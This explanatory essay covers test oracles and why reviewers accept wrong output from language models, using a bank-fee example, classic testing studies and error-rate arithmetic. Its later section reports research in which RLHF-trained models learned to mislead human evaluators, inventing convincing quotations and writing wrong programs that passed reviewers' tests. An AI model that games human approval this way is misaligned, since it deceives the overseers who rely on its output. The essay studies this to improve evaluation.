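# Test oracles and generative AI: why output with no expected result tends to be accepted, and how to judge it

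## What a test oracle is, and when there is none

In software testing, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is acceptable. It can be a stored answer, a rule, another program or a person who knows the subject. Testers can automate running a program fairly easily, but judging its output is harder. They call the difficulty of finding a trustworthy way to judge it the oracle problem. The problem is older than generative AI, but large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants) have made it an everyday one. Most of the text these models write has no correct version to compare it with, so people read it and send it out if it looks right.

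Where an oracle exists, it usually takes the form of a test case, which pairs an input with its expected result. The expected result is the correct output, or a description of it, that someone wrote down before running the test. *The software testing technical terms*, a glossary from the German testing company imbus, follows the ISO standard for the field and also includes preconditions and actions in the test case. Under a companion entry, imbus' *expected result*, the prediction must be based on the specification or another source.

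Suppose a bank's fee schedule sets a 2% charge for foreign cash withdrawals, with a minimum of €3. A customer asks the bank's AI assistant what it costs to withdraw €100 abroad, and the assistant answers €2. That is 2% of €100, but it is below the minimum, so the right answer is €3. Comparing the assistant's answer with an expected result would have caught the mistake, but no tester had written one down for this question beforehand.

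The term "test oracle" first appeared in William Howden's work of 1978, according to the standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015). Howden later described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output for correctness, which could be tables, values worked out by hand, simulated results or informal descriptions of requirements. Michael Bolton, who quotes that passage in a 2015 post on his testing site DevelopSense, objects to the stress on correctness because a calculator that shows the right sum in white digits on a white background is correct but useless. He prefers to call an oracle a means of recognising a problem. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* is similarly cautious, describing an oracle as a tool that helps someone decide whether a program passed, but sometimes points them to the wrong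 decision.

### Weyuker's non-testable programs

Much of the early writing on testing took for granted that there was an oracle, a tester or external mechanism that could accurately decide whether an output was correct. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called this the oracle assumption and attacked it in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). She considered a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if one is possible in theory but working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. Testers can still run such a program, but they can't tell from the output whether it worked.

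She sorted such programs into three classes. Programs in the first class were written because nobody knew the answer. Those in the second produce too much output to verify in practice, even if any single line would be easy to check. In the third, the tester has misunderstood the specification and so compares the output with the wrong standard. Such a tester can accept wrong output and reject correct output. For example, a reviewer at the bank who remembers the 2% but has forgotten the minimum will accept the wrong answer, €2, and would reject the correct one, €3.

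Weyuker noted that testers can still find errors in these programs, because they can often be certain that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. If a program reports a large company's assets as $300, a tester can reject that figure without knowing the true one. A check that can show some outputs to be wrong without the right one for comparison is called a partial oracle.

Her other example has more structure. Suppose a program computes sines, and the tester wants to check its value for sin 42° with no table to hand. She remembers that sin 30° = 0.5 and sin 45° = 0.7071. The sine rises all the way from 0° to 90°, so sin 42° must lie between those two values. A little geometry then tightens the lower end. Between 30° and 45° the sine curve bulges above the straight line that joins its end points, and 42° is twelve fifteenths of the way along, where the line has reached

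0.5 + (12/15) × (0.7071 − 0.5) = 0.6657.

The answer must therefore lie between 0.6657 and 0.7071, a range one fifth as wide as the one she started with. The true value is 0.6691, so a program that returned 0.69 would still pass this check despite being about 3% too high.

A partial oracle is more likely to catch an error when the output is far wrong. A large company with $300 is absurd, but a total that left out one subsidiary could look plausible, as does the assistant's €2, which is an ordinary bank fee. Partial oracles still find real faults. A tester who commented under Bolton's post on DevelopSense was checking a tool for complex rule-based calculations while waiting for an expert to supply the expected results. Before the results arrived, the tester found two errors, one of them a value that went up where it should have gone down.

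Kaner recalls that practitioners hardly noticed Weyuker's argument until 1998, when Doug Hoffman gave a conference talk on oracles. Hoffman argued that even a test with an expected result can mislead. If a program adds 2 and 2 and returns 4, it matches the expected result, but if it takes ten hours, something is badly broken. A test can also fail when the system is working correctly. For example, a tester may expect a printer to produce a page within a minute, but the page is late because another computer has just sent the printer a long document. Every expected result covers only part of a system's behaviour, because nobody can write down everything about the state the system should end up in.

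### Soundness, completeness and the two error rates

Kaner calls it a miss when the oracle accepts a wrong output and a false alarm when it rejects an acceptable one.

Barr and colleagues supply the formal version. Let *a* stand for a test activity, which is roughly what the tester did to the system and what she then observed. An oracle *D* is a partial function from test activities to true or false. True means accept and false means reject; "partial" means that for some *a* there may be no verdict at all. Next to *D* they put the ground truth *G*, a purely conceptual oracle that has a verdict on everything and is always right. Except in trivial cases nobody has access to *G*. It serves as something to measure *D* against:

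- *D* is sound if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*. Whatever the oracle accepts really is acceptable.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*. The oracle accepts everything that is acceptable.

Both properties are all-or-nothing, and Barr and colleagues grant that an oracle cannot in general have both. For actual reviewers and checks it is more useful to ask how often each mistake happens:

- the miss rate *m*, the share of wrong outputs that the oracle accepts: P(*D(a)* = true | *G(a)* = false);
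- the false alarm rate *f*, the share of acceptable outputs that it rejects: P(*D(a)* = false | *G(a)* = true).

A sound oracle has *m* = 0 and a complete one has *f* = 0, but an oracle with *f* = 0 is not necessarily complete. For example, a check that never returns a verdict raises no false alarms, but it isn't complete because it has accepted nothing.

The sine example shows why the difference between "no verdict" and "accept" matters. A value outside the range from 0.6657 to 0.7071 is certainly wrong, but one inside it may be right or wrong, so strictly speaking the check has no verdict on it. In practice the value is accepted because the check didn't reject it, much as a text is accepted when a reviewer has glanced at it and noticed nothing wrong. If "no verdict" is treated as "accept", Weyuker's range check is complete, with *f* = 0, but far from sound.

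Suppose, for illustration, that the bank's assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a human reviewer has *m* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.05. The reviewer passes 40 wrong answers and sends back 45 good ones. Of the 895 answers that reach customers, 40 are wrong, or about 4.5%. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been wrong, the same reviewer would have passed 4 wrong answers, and the result would look excellent even though the reviewing was no better. The reviewer's log doesn't show *m*. It records 895 acceptances, and somebody has to establish the right answer for at least a sample of them before anyone can tell which were misses.

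People who evaluate classifiers use other names for the same counts. The *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026), a course text of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, defines recall as the proportion of actual positives that a model correctly predicts. If "positive" means "wrong output", recall is 1 − *m*. But many people would call a passed test a positive result, and for them a false positive is a miss, so plainer words such as "miss" are safer.

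A person or a model acting as an oracle may give two different verdicts on the same output. For such cases, Barr and colleagues define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1. They call it sound if a probability of acceptance clearly above one half implies that the output is acceptable. The tester can then repeat the check to reach any desired level of confidence. However, the condition has to hold for each output, and repetition doesn't correct a consistent error, such as a reviewer checking against the wrong fee every time.

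Barr and colleagues sort oracles into four types by the source of the verdict. A specified oracle checks behaviour against a formal specification, such as a fee rule that a program can evaluate. A derived oracle uses other material, such as documentation, an earlier version of the system, a second version made independently (a pseudo-oracle) or a known relation between several outputs (a metamorphic relation). An implicit oracle detects behaviour that is wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash. A human oracle is a person who judges the output because no automatic means is available. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that they collected, only 56 dealt with the lack of an automated oracle, although they say that most testing in industry is done by people who don't have one.

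### Four ways in which generated text lacks an oracle

Some generated text does have a good oracle. Huyen (2025), in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of code. One problem in HumanEval, an OpenAI benchmark for code-writing models, asks for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, and it comes with seven test cases and their expected results. Many different programs would solve the problem, but the tester can run the function and compare its output with the expected results, without judging how the program is written. A letter or a piece of advice can't be run, and the oracle for it can be missing for four different reasons.

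One reason a test oracle may be missing is that the output is open-ended, meaning that many different texts would be acceptable. Huyen points out that nobody can list all the correct responses to such a task for comparison. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find the same with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Correctness there is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of answers is good, and which ones count may depend on whether a product manager or a technical lead is asking. Each answer can still be clearly right or wrong, but the tester has no complete list to check it against, and requiring an exact match with any one good answer would reject nearly all the others.

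Sometimes nobody knows the right answer. Weyuker describes this case as a program written to find the answer. Much of what people ask of language models is like this, such as a forecast for next year or an explanation of why sales fell in March. Huyen adds a newer case, in which models outperform human experts on some tasks, so an expert's opinion no longer settles whether the output is right.

In other cases a correct answer exists, but finding it takes too much work. Huyen gives the example of a book summary. Gibberish is easy to spot, but to check a coherent summary the reviewer may have to read the book, which takes up the time the summary was meant to save. Aleti (2023), in *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems*, points out that these systems need a very large number of test cases, and that labelling them one by one can be infeasible. Barr and colleagues divide what they call the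 human oracle cost into the number of things a person has to check and the effort of understanding each one. Generated text increases both, since a model can produce pages of it in the time a person needs to read a paragraph.

The remaining reason is that quality can be a matter of judgement. Aleti observes that evaluators may disagree about the same output, which makes it hard to establish a single ground truth, *G*. The book summary has a ground truth that takes a lot of work to consult, whereas the tone of a condolence letter may have a different ground truth for each reader. Barr and colleagues write that one could argue a human oracle is both sound and complete, but that correctness then becomes a subjective assessment. On that view, a reader cannot be mistaken about whether the letter is moving, and *m* and *f* have no meaning until someone decides whose judgement counts.

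The same prompt can also give different outputs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a test may pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the system, as Huo and colleagues stress. A tester can still judge each output, so there is still an oracle, but one correct output no longer shows that the system works. If the assistant quotes the wrong fee in one conversation out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong, and even ten independent runs have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of all being correct.

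Like the book summary, the bank assistant's answer of €2 is one that people could check but mostly don't. Checking one answer against the fee schedule takes a minute, but checking a day's conversations about different products and charges would take a whole department, so people skim. Many different sentences could correctly tell the customer that the withdrawal costs €3, but the fee itself is fixed and the bank knows it, so this answer is easier to judge than most that have no expected result. The error is still easy to overlook, because €2 is plausible and the assistant calculated the 2% correctly before leaving out the €3 minimum. Most similar questions would not expose the error either, because 2% reaches the minimum on withdrawals of €150 or more. An assistant that ignores the minimum gives the correct €4 for a withdrawal of €200 and is wrong only on withdrawals below €150.

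## How "no failing test" becomes "no problem"

Suppose a manager at the bank asks whether the new assistant quotes fees correctly. A colleague has put thirty questions to it, read the answers and noticed nothing wrong, so he reports no failures and the manager approves the assistant. In one of the thirty answers, the assistant gave €2 as the cost of withdrawing €100 abroad. The reasoning that let this through runs as follows:

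1. Nobody wrote down an expected result for the question.
2. Without an expected result, the colleague had nothing to compare the answer with.
3. A test fails only when a comparison turns up a difference, so no test failed.
4. The list of failures is empty, and the manager reads the empty list as a pass.
5. The bank now treats the pass as evidence that the assistant quotes fees correctly.

The mistake is in step 4. A list of failures is empty both when 500 comparisons have all come out right and when nobody has compared anything. The colleague had no verdict on the €2, and the manager counted that as "accept". A bank that always did this would accept every output, right or wrong, so its false alarm rate would be 0 and its miss rate 1.

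Most reviewers at least read the answers, which should lower the miss rate. How much it falls depends on what they look for.

### Why reading tends to end in acceptance

Glenford Myers gives a psychological explanation in *The Art of Software Testing*, first published in 1979. His first principle is that every test case needs a definition of the expected output. Without one, he warns, a tester will probably take a plausible wrong result for a correct one, because of "the eye seeing what it wants to see". Myers thinks testers subconsciously want to see the correct result, even though their job is to find errors. He recommends specifying the correct output precisely in advance, which encourages the tester to examine the actual output in detail.

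It matters that the expected result is decided in advance. Someone who has to write down the fee for €100 before asking the assistant will open the fee schedule and find the €3 minimum. Someone who sees "€2" first is more likely to ask whether €2 makes sense, work out that 2% of €100 is €2, and stop there. That calculation leaves out the minimum, just as the assistant did, so it can't expose the mistake.

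Weyuker described much the same habit in her 1982 paper on non-testable programs. Testers who have no oracle often eyeball the output and accept it if it "looks okay". She thought accepting wrong output was a more common oracle error than rejecting correct output. One likely reason is that testers who reject correct output have to explain what is wrong with it and may well discover their mistake while trying, but those who accept wrong output just move on.

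Bolton applied the argument to language models in an October 2023 post on DevelopSense. He was responding to Vipul Kocher, a fellow tester who was building tools for testing AI models and had posted a testing challenge on LinkedIn. Kocher had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to write banking tests, though he acknowledged having little banking experience. He expected that AI would soon be able to do what a very large percentage of testers did then.

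Bolton divides people who look at such output into "Supporters" and "Critics". Supporters test to confirm that a product works, and ask whether the output is correct. They organise their work around written test cases. Critics test to find out what could go wrong, and ask whether there is a problem. They may use test cases for some purposes, but they don't organise their work around them.

Bolton argues that Supporters have no test cases for a language model's output, so they say it looks okay and stop there. In his words, "No test cases means no failing test cases, which means no problem." Critics would instead look for problems, for example by using the list of typical LLM failures that Bolton and his colleague James Bach have drawn up.

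He adds that supporters write no report because they think there is nothing to report. Critics may not write one either, because they quickly find more problems than they have time to list, and explaining why something is wrong takes far more effort than producing it did. A manager who waits for complaints may therefore hear none from either group.

Bolton offers no data for this argument. He says that Supporters vastly outnumber Critics but doesn't count either, and he describes what each group would do without observing them. He admits that Critics have preconceptions too, but thinks this matters less because nobody gets hurt if the problems they warned about never appear. That is too generous to the Critics, because a reviewer who sends back correct answers keeps customers waiting and costs the bank money. The false alarm rate therefore needs measuring as well as the miss rate.

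Confirmatory checks are also worth running, and Bolton accepts part of this when he allows Critics to use test cases for automated checking. One tester who commented under his post writes test cases as a checklist, because people forget things from one version of the software to the next and a colleague may not think of the same paths. Language models' answers also vary from run to run, which is another reason to run checks. If the assistant gets the €100 question wrong one time in ten, asking it fifty times leaves only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of seeing no error, and a short program can compare each quoted fee with €3 in seconds. Few people would read fifty nearly identical answers with the same care. The check confirms only one small fact, and the manager's mistake was to draw the same conclusion without any checks.

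### What a "looks okay" is worth

A general formula gives the value of a reviewer's approval. Let *p* be the share of the assistant's answers that are correct, and suppose for now that the reviewer raises no false alarms. All the correct answers then get through, along with a share *m* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

| Miss rate *m* | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.95 |
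|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 77% | 93% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 59% | 85% | 96% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 95% |

With *p* = 0.8, an unreviewed answer has an 80% chance of being correct. If a reviewer with a miss rate of 0.3 accepts the answer, that chance rises to 93%, but with a miss rate of 0.7 it rises only to 85%. With a miss rate of 1 it stays at 80%, so the bank learns nothing about the accepted answers from the review it paid for.

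Before the review, the odds that an answer is correct are *p* to 1 − *p*, or 4 to 1 in this example. Acceptance multiplies these odds by 1/*m*, so a reviewer with *m* = 0.7 improves them to about 5.7 to 1. If the reviewer also raises false alarms, the multiplier becomes (1 − *f*)/*m*. For a reviewer with *m* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the multiplier is 1, so acceptance leaves the odds unchanged. This reviewer looks conscientious because he sends back one answer in ten, but the bank would do as well to send back one in ten at random.

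The multiplier can even fall below 1, as it does on small withdrawals for the reviewer who has forgotten the €3 minimum. The bank would be better off without his review of those withdrawals.

### How many visible faults testers notice

Researchers can measure a miss rate by using programs whose faults they already know. Basili and Selby (1985) did this in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* with 74 testers: 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, who had ten years' experience on average. They tested four small programs that other people had written: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list-processing utilities and a database of bibliographic references. The programs contained 34 faults in total. Most were mistakes from the programs' history, and the researchers had planted others.

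Each tester worked on three programs, using a different technique for each:

- **Code reading.** Testers didn't run the program. They worked out from the source code what each part did, built this up into a description of the whole, and compared the description with the specification.
- **Functional testing.** Testers chose inputs from the specification, ran the program and noted where its behaviour differed from what they thought the specification required.
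- **Structural testing.** Testers saw the source code but no specification, and chose inputs that would execute every statement. Once they had finished running the program, they received the specification and compared it with the output they had kept.

For the two techniques that involved running the program, testers used software that secretly saved every input they tried. Basili and Selby could therefore compare the faults that showed up in the output each tester saw with the faults that the tester reported. The testers noticed 70.3% of the faults that showed up. They overlooked the other 30% or so, even though they had a specification to check the output against.

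That is a miss rate of about 0.3, the row of the table where 80% correct becomes 93%. The match isn't exact, because Basili and Selby counted faults, while *m* is the share of wrong outputs that testers accept. A single fault can spoil several outputs, and testers got credit for finding it even if they spotted it in only one, so *m* may have been higher.

The conditions also favoured the testers, who knew that their job was to find faults and had at least six to find in every program. A reviewer at the bank expects most answers to be right, may not have the fee schedule open, and is reading fluent prose, which makes errors harder to spot. The figure of 0.3 therefore seems optimistic for that reviewer, although it comes from code rather than text.

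Among the professionals, the most advanced group found more faults than the others, but years of experience correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of faults found. The testers' inputs executed 97% of the program statements on average, and Basili and Selby found no correlation between this coverage and the number of faults that testers found.

They also asked the professionals to estimate what percentage of the faults they had found. Code readers' estimates followed their actual results fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.79. For structural testers the correlation was 0.57, and for functional testers there was none. Some of the faults that functional testers missed had never appeared in their output, so they had no way of knowing about them. Of the three methods, functional testing is the closest to what people do with a chatbot when they try some inputs and compare the output with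 an idea of what it should be. A person who has done this and feels that little slipped through may be badly mistaken.

Functional testers studied the specification before they saw any output, whereas structural testers received the specification afterwards. Among the professionals, functional testers noticed 18.5% more of the visible faults. This fits Myers's advice to settle the expected output in advance, and his view that people judge output better if they already know what it should be. But it is only a hint, because the structural testers also had to work without rerunning the program, and in the first group of students the two techniques did equally well on this measure.

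### Testing without written test cases

If written test cases protect testers from accepting wrong output, testers who have them should find more defects than those who don't. Researchers in Finland tested this in 2007 by comparing test-case-based testing with exploratory testing. Test-case-based testers write their test cases before carrying them out, while exploratory testers make up each test as they go, based on what they have just seen.

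Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, describe that experiment and their own replication of it. In the original, 79 master's students tested jEdit, an open-source text editor, with both its real faults and others the researchers had added. Each student had one 90-minute session with test cases and another without, on different features of the editor. The students had written the test cases beforehand, which took them seven hours on average. They found slightly more defects without test cases, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088).

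Itkonen and Mäntylä removed the time limit in the replication, because 90 minutes might have been too short for students to benefit fully from their test cases. This time 51 students did slightly better with test cases, but the difference could again have been due to chance (p = 0.093). Writing and running the test cases took 19.5 hours on average, compared with 4.6 hours for exploratory testing, so students found 0.33 defects an hour with test cases and 1.49 without.

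For *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) split 24 practitioners and 46 students into two equal groups. Each group had 90 minutes in total, which for the group using test cases included the time to write them. The exploratory group found more than four times as many defects.

| Experiment | Testers | Time | Defects per tester without test cases | Defects per tester with test cases |
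|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2007 | 79 students | 90 minutes of testing, plus about 7 hours writing test cases | 7.04 | 6.37 |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä | 51 students | No limit; about 14 hours writing test cases | 5.47 | 6.06 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 24 practitioners, 46 students | 90 minutes for everything | 8.34 | 1.83 |

The large gap in the last row probably reflects how much of the 90 minutes went on writing test cases. Afzal and colleagues say that their data can't explain the gap, and suggest that exploratory testers may have covered more of the program. The two Finnish experiments are more useful for judging who notices errors, because everyone had time to test. They found small differences in opposite directions, as one would expect if written test cases had little effect on how many defects people find.

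Test cases did affect the number of false reports, meaning duplicates, reports that the researchers couldn't understand and reports of defects that didn't exist. In the original experiment, students made about twice as many false reports with test cases as without. In the replication, students averaged 2.90 with test cases and 1.84 without. Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that people working from a document report every departure from it without thinking about what the symptoms mean, and may not notice when the test case itself is wrong. Afzal and colleagues also found more false reports with test cases, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

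Bolton favours exploratory testing, but in DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency* he concluded that he couldn't count the 2007 experiment as a win. Of the 79 students, 63 had never tested software before, and the paper mentioned no specific training in exploratory methods. He wrote that comparing two approaches in the hands of novices is like asking whether novice jugglers drop more balls or knives. He also objected that the researchers left the seven hours of preparation out of their measure of efficiency and gave no details of which bugs each approach had found or missed.

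Later work answers some of these criticisms. Itkonen and Mäntylä counted preparation time, and they report that the students' training included a 90-minute lecture on exploratory testing. Afzal and colleagues recruited practitioners with an average of four years of testing experience, who also found more defects without test cases. Bolton's complaint about the missing stories still stands, because all three experiments report counts and categories of defects but include little about how the testers noticed them.

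A reader who disagreed with Bolton argued in the comments that computer science students aren't unskilled in the relevant sense, because they understand how an application should work. In other words, they had an oracle. The instructions for the exploratory sessions also told students to use the editor's documentation and their own knowledge, and Afzal and colleagues gave both groups the same user's guide for finding the expected outputs. The exploratory testers had no written test cases, but they could find out what the right output was, and they had clear instructions to look for defects.

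In the replication, three to four times as many students said they had needed to know jEdit better when they tested without test cases as when they tested with them. Many thought they should have studied the manual more thoroughly first, which writing test cases had presumably forced them to do. Part of the benefit of a test case may therefore come from the reading needed to write it.

Itkonen and Mäntylä also caution against judging test cases by defect counts alone. An organisation may need test cases to repeat the same tests after each change, to show a regulator or a client what it has tested, or to divide work among many people. These needs grow with the size of the organisation, and a bank has most of them.

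### What testers use as an oracle instead

*The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing* (Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2012) supplied some of the detail Bolton had asked for. The researchers watched eight professionals test their own companies' products, mostly software for engineers, in twelve sessions at four organisations. A researcher sat beside each tester, filmed the screen and asked the tester to think aloud. The testers recognised 88 separate failures without a detailed written description of the expected results.

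The researchers sorted these failures by the main kind of knowledge that the tester had used to recognise each one:

- **Knowledge of the system (41 failures).** One tester saw an empty date field printed as 1.1.1970 and recognised it at once, because she had met the same fault elsewhere in the product.
- **General knowledge of software (27 failures).** These were crashes, typing errors, broken layouts and the like, and they were obvious to the researcher as well.
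- **Knowledge of the subject or its users (20 failures).** One program produced control files for machines that manufacture steel parts, but it also produced them for concrete parts. A tester who knew the industry saw immediately that this was wrong.

So 61 of the 88 failures, or 69%, took knowledge of the product or its field to recognize. An intelligent outsider could have read the same screens and seen nothing wrong. The assistant's €2 fee is this kind of error, because only someone who knows about the minimum, or looks it up, can see that the fee is wrong.

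Some testers who didn't know the correct result did the same calculation with another tool and compared its answer with the program's. Others could tell that a feature had changed for the worse without being able to say exactly what it should do. Itkonen and colleagues compare this to Weyuker's partial oracles. Many of the failures were outside the part of the product the tester had set out to examine, so a prepared list of expected results would have helped little.

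The field study has no miss rate, because nobody knew how many failures the testers had overlooked. The eight testers averaged more than five years' experience in their fields, and managers had picked them out as good testers. The study is good evidence that knowledgeable people can manage without written expected results, but it can't show how often they succeed.

### Tests that are likely to pass

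Even a tester with a good oracle can end up with no failing tests, by choosing tests that the program will probably pass. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) call this a positive test strategy, the tendency to test an idea with cases that would support it. In two experiments with people of varying expertise, they found that testers mostly checked the behavior described in the specification and seldom tried anything else. Greater expertise and fuller specifications reduced the tendency, but only partly.

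In *Positive Test Bias in Software Testing Among Professionals*, Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues (1993) report that testers ran about four tests designed to show that the program worked for every one that challenged it. They also report that skilled computer scientists who had no specification made one up, then tested against it in the same one-sided way. A reviewer without the fee schedule may do something similar by reading "€2", inferring a 2% rule from it and finding that the answer fits the rule.

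The bias is hard to get rid of. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) found strong evidence of it in every condition tested, and in some cases the bias was stronger when the program contained errors. The researchers also had testers talk aloud as they worked, and concluded that the specification drove the testers' ideas about what to test. *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?* (Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) studies the same pattern under the name "confirmatory behaviour".

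These studies are about which tests people choose, so they don't measure how often people accept a wrong output once they see it. But they do show another way to end up with no failing tests. Suppose a tester at the bank is thinking of the 2% fee and writes three test cases, for withdrawals of €200, €300 and €500, with expected fees of €4, €6 and €10. The assistant gets all three right even though it ignores the minimum fee. The tester has followed Myers's principle, with an expected result for every test, but has learned nothing about small withdrawals, where the minimum applies.

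Missing documents are therefore a weak explanation for why people accept wrong output. Students without test cases found about as many defects as students with them, as long as they could find out what the editor should do and were trying to find faults. The tester with three passing test cases had the documents but was only looking for confirmation. A missing oracle and a confirming attitude explain the acceptance better, but the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments removed the oracle or changed the attitude while keeping everything else the same. The partial benefit of fuller specifications suggests that documents can still supply part of what is missing. At the bank, the colleague with thirty questions would probably have gained more from the fee schedule and an instruction to find a wrong answer than from a form with thirty boxes to tick.

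## Why fluent wrong text passes inspection

Basili and Selby's testers overlooked about 30% of the visible faults, even under favourable conditions. Several causes can raise the miss rate for people reading an LLM's answers, but the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers have used LLM text itself to measure the effects of wording, training on human approval and deference to machines. The best figures on reviewers' workload come from studies of programmers, and the idea that people overlook more errors when errors are rare comes from other fields.

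### A wrong answer reads like a right one

Weyuker's tester could reject $300 as a large company's assets because broken programs often produce absurd results. A faulty line of code may drop several digits, and nothing later in the program makes the result look sensible again. A language model writes by predicting likely next words, so a wrong answer is worded like a right one, and any figure in it is usually about the right size. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) argues that this fluency gives readers an illusion of understanding, but it offers no experiment.

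*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell from a model's text alone whether its answer is correct. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants had multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2, and others had trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

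The researchers scored these estimates by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a reader gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The three groups of readers scored 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were more likely to be wrong, but little of it reached the reader.

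Most of these readers lacked specialist knowledge, and the researchers had chosen questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. An expert reading a current model's answers might do better or worse. But the result does show that readers with only the wording to go on can tell little about whether an answer is correct.

Omissions are even harder to notice, because there is no wrong sentence to find. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes an AI-generated review that seemed competent at first but left out eleven of the assigned papers, which only someone who knew the field could have spotted.

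Good prose used to be some evidence of care. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) points out that reviewers of academic papers treated clear writing as a sign of clear thinking, which did no harm while writing well took effort. Now that anyone can get competent prose on demand, Kostakos wants reviewers to ignore most of it. A clue is useful only if it turns up more often in good work than in bad. If 95% of correct answers and 94% of wrong ones are well written, the quality of the writing barely helps a reader tell them apart.

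### Length and a confident tone

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of the explanations but kept the answers the same. They had the models write explanations in nine styles, combining three levels of confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure") with three lengths. The long explanations typically ran 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest explanations gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words.

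The 179 readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. Long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, since their AUC was 0.54, compared with 0.57 for bare answers. At the bank, a reply that works through 2% of €100 step by step would probably persuade more people than a bare "€2", although both leave out the €3 minimum.

Tone also had a strong effect. Readers lowered their estimates when the text said "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases in which the tone happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know what to replace it with. That would still help a reviewer, who could look up the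 doubtful answer.

### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and developers build a second model to predict these ratings, then adjust the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook errors, the training can reward convincing but wrong text as well as correct text.

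Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python, and asked them to judge outputs from before and after the training without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

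For the questions about passages, Wen and colleagues tried ratings from people who judged answers to this task and ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and pick the better one. They had too few human ratings of programs and had found that their programmers mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

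| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Change in share of all outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

People approved more outputs after the training, although it barely improved correctness. The two middle columns show miss rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. For programs, ignoring false alarms (correct programs that reviewers rejected), a reviewer's approval multiplied the odds that a program was correct by about 3.4 before the training and by only 2.1 after it.

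Programmers reviewing the code spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's, and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewer wrote, whereas the earlier model's usually failed the first one. On the passages, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including quotations containing statistics.

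Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers instead of approval. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding approval rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. For wordiness, they cite a 2023 study by Samia Kabir and colleagues that compared ChatGPT's programming answers with those on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that after the whole training procedure, models answered on average 25% fewer questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. Most of that drop came from an earlier step, in which models imitate example answers, rather than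 from RLHF itself. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased both satisfaction and misleading language. After training, more than 80% of responses got the top rating, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and misleading use of true statements all became more common on a benchmark of shopping advice.

None of this gives a miss rate for the assistants that people use now. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that ordinary training can make errors harder to see, but their models had seven billion parameters, which was small even then. Three minutes is also very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and developers of current models may train them differently.

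### Deference to a machine's answer

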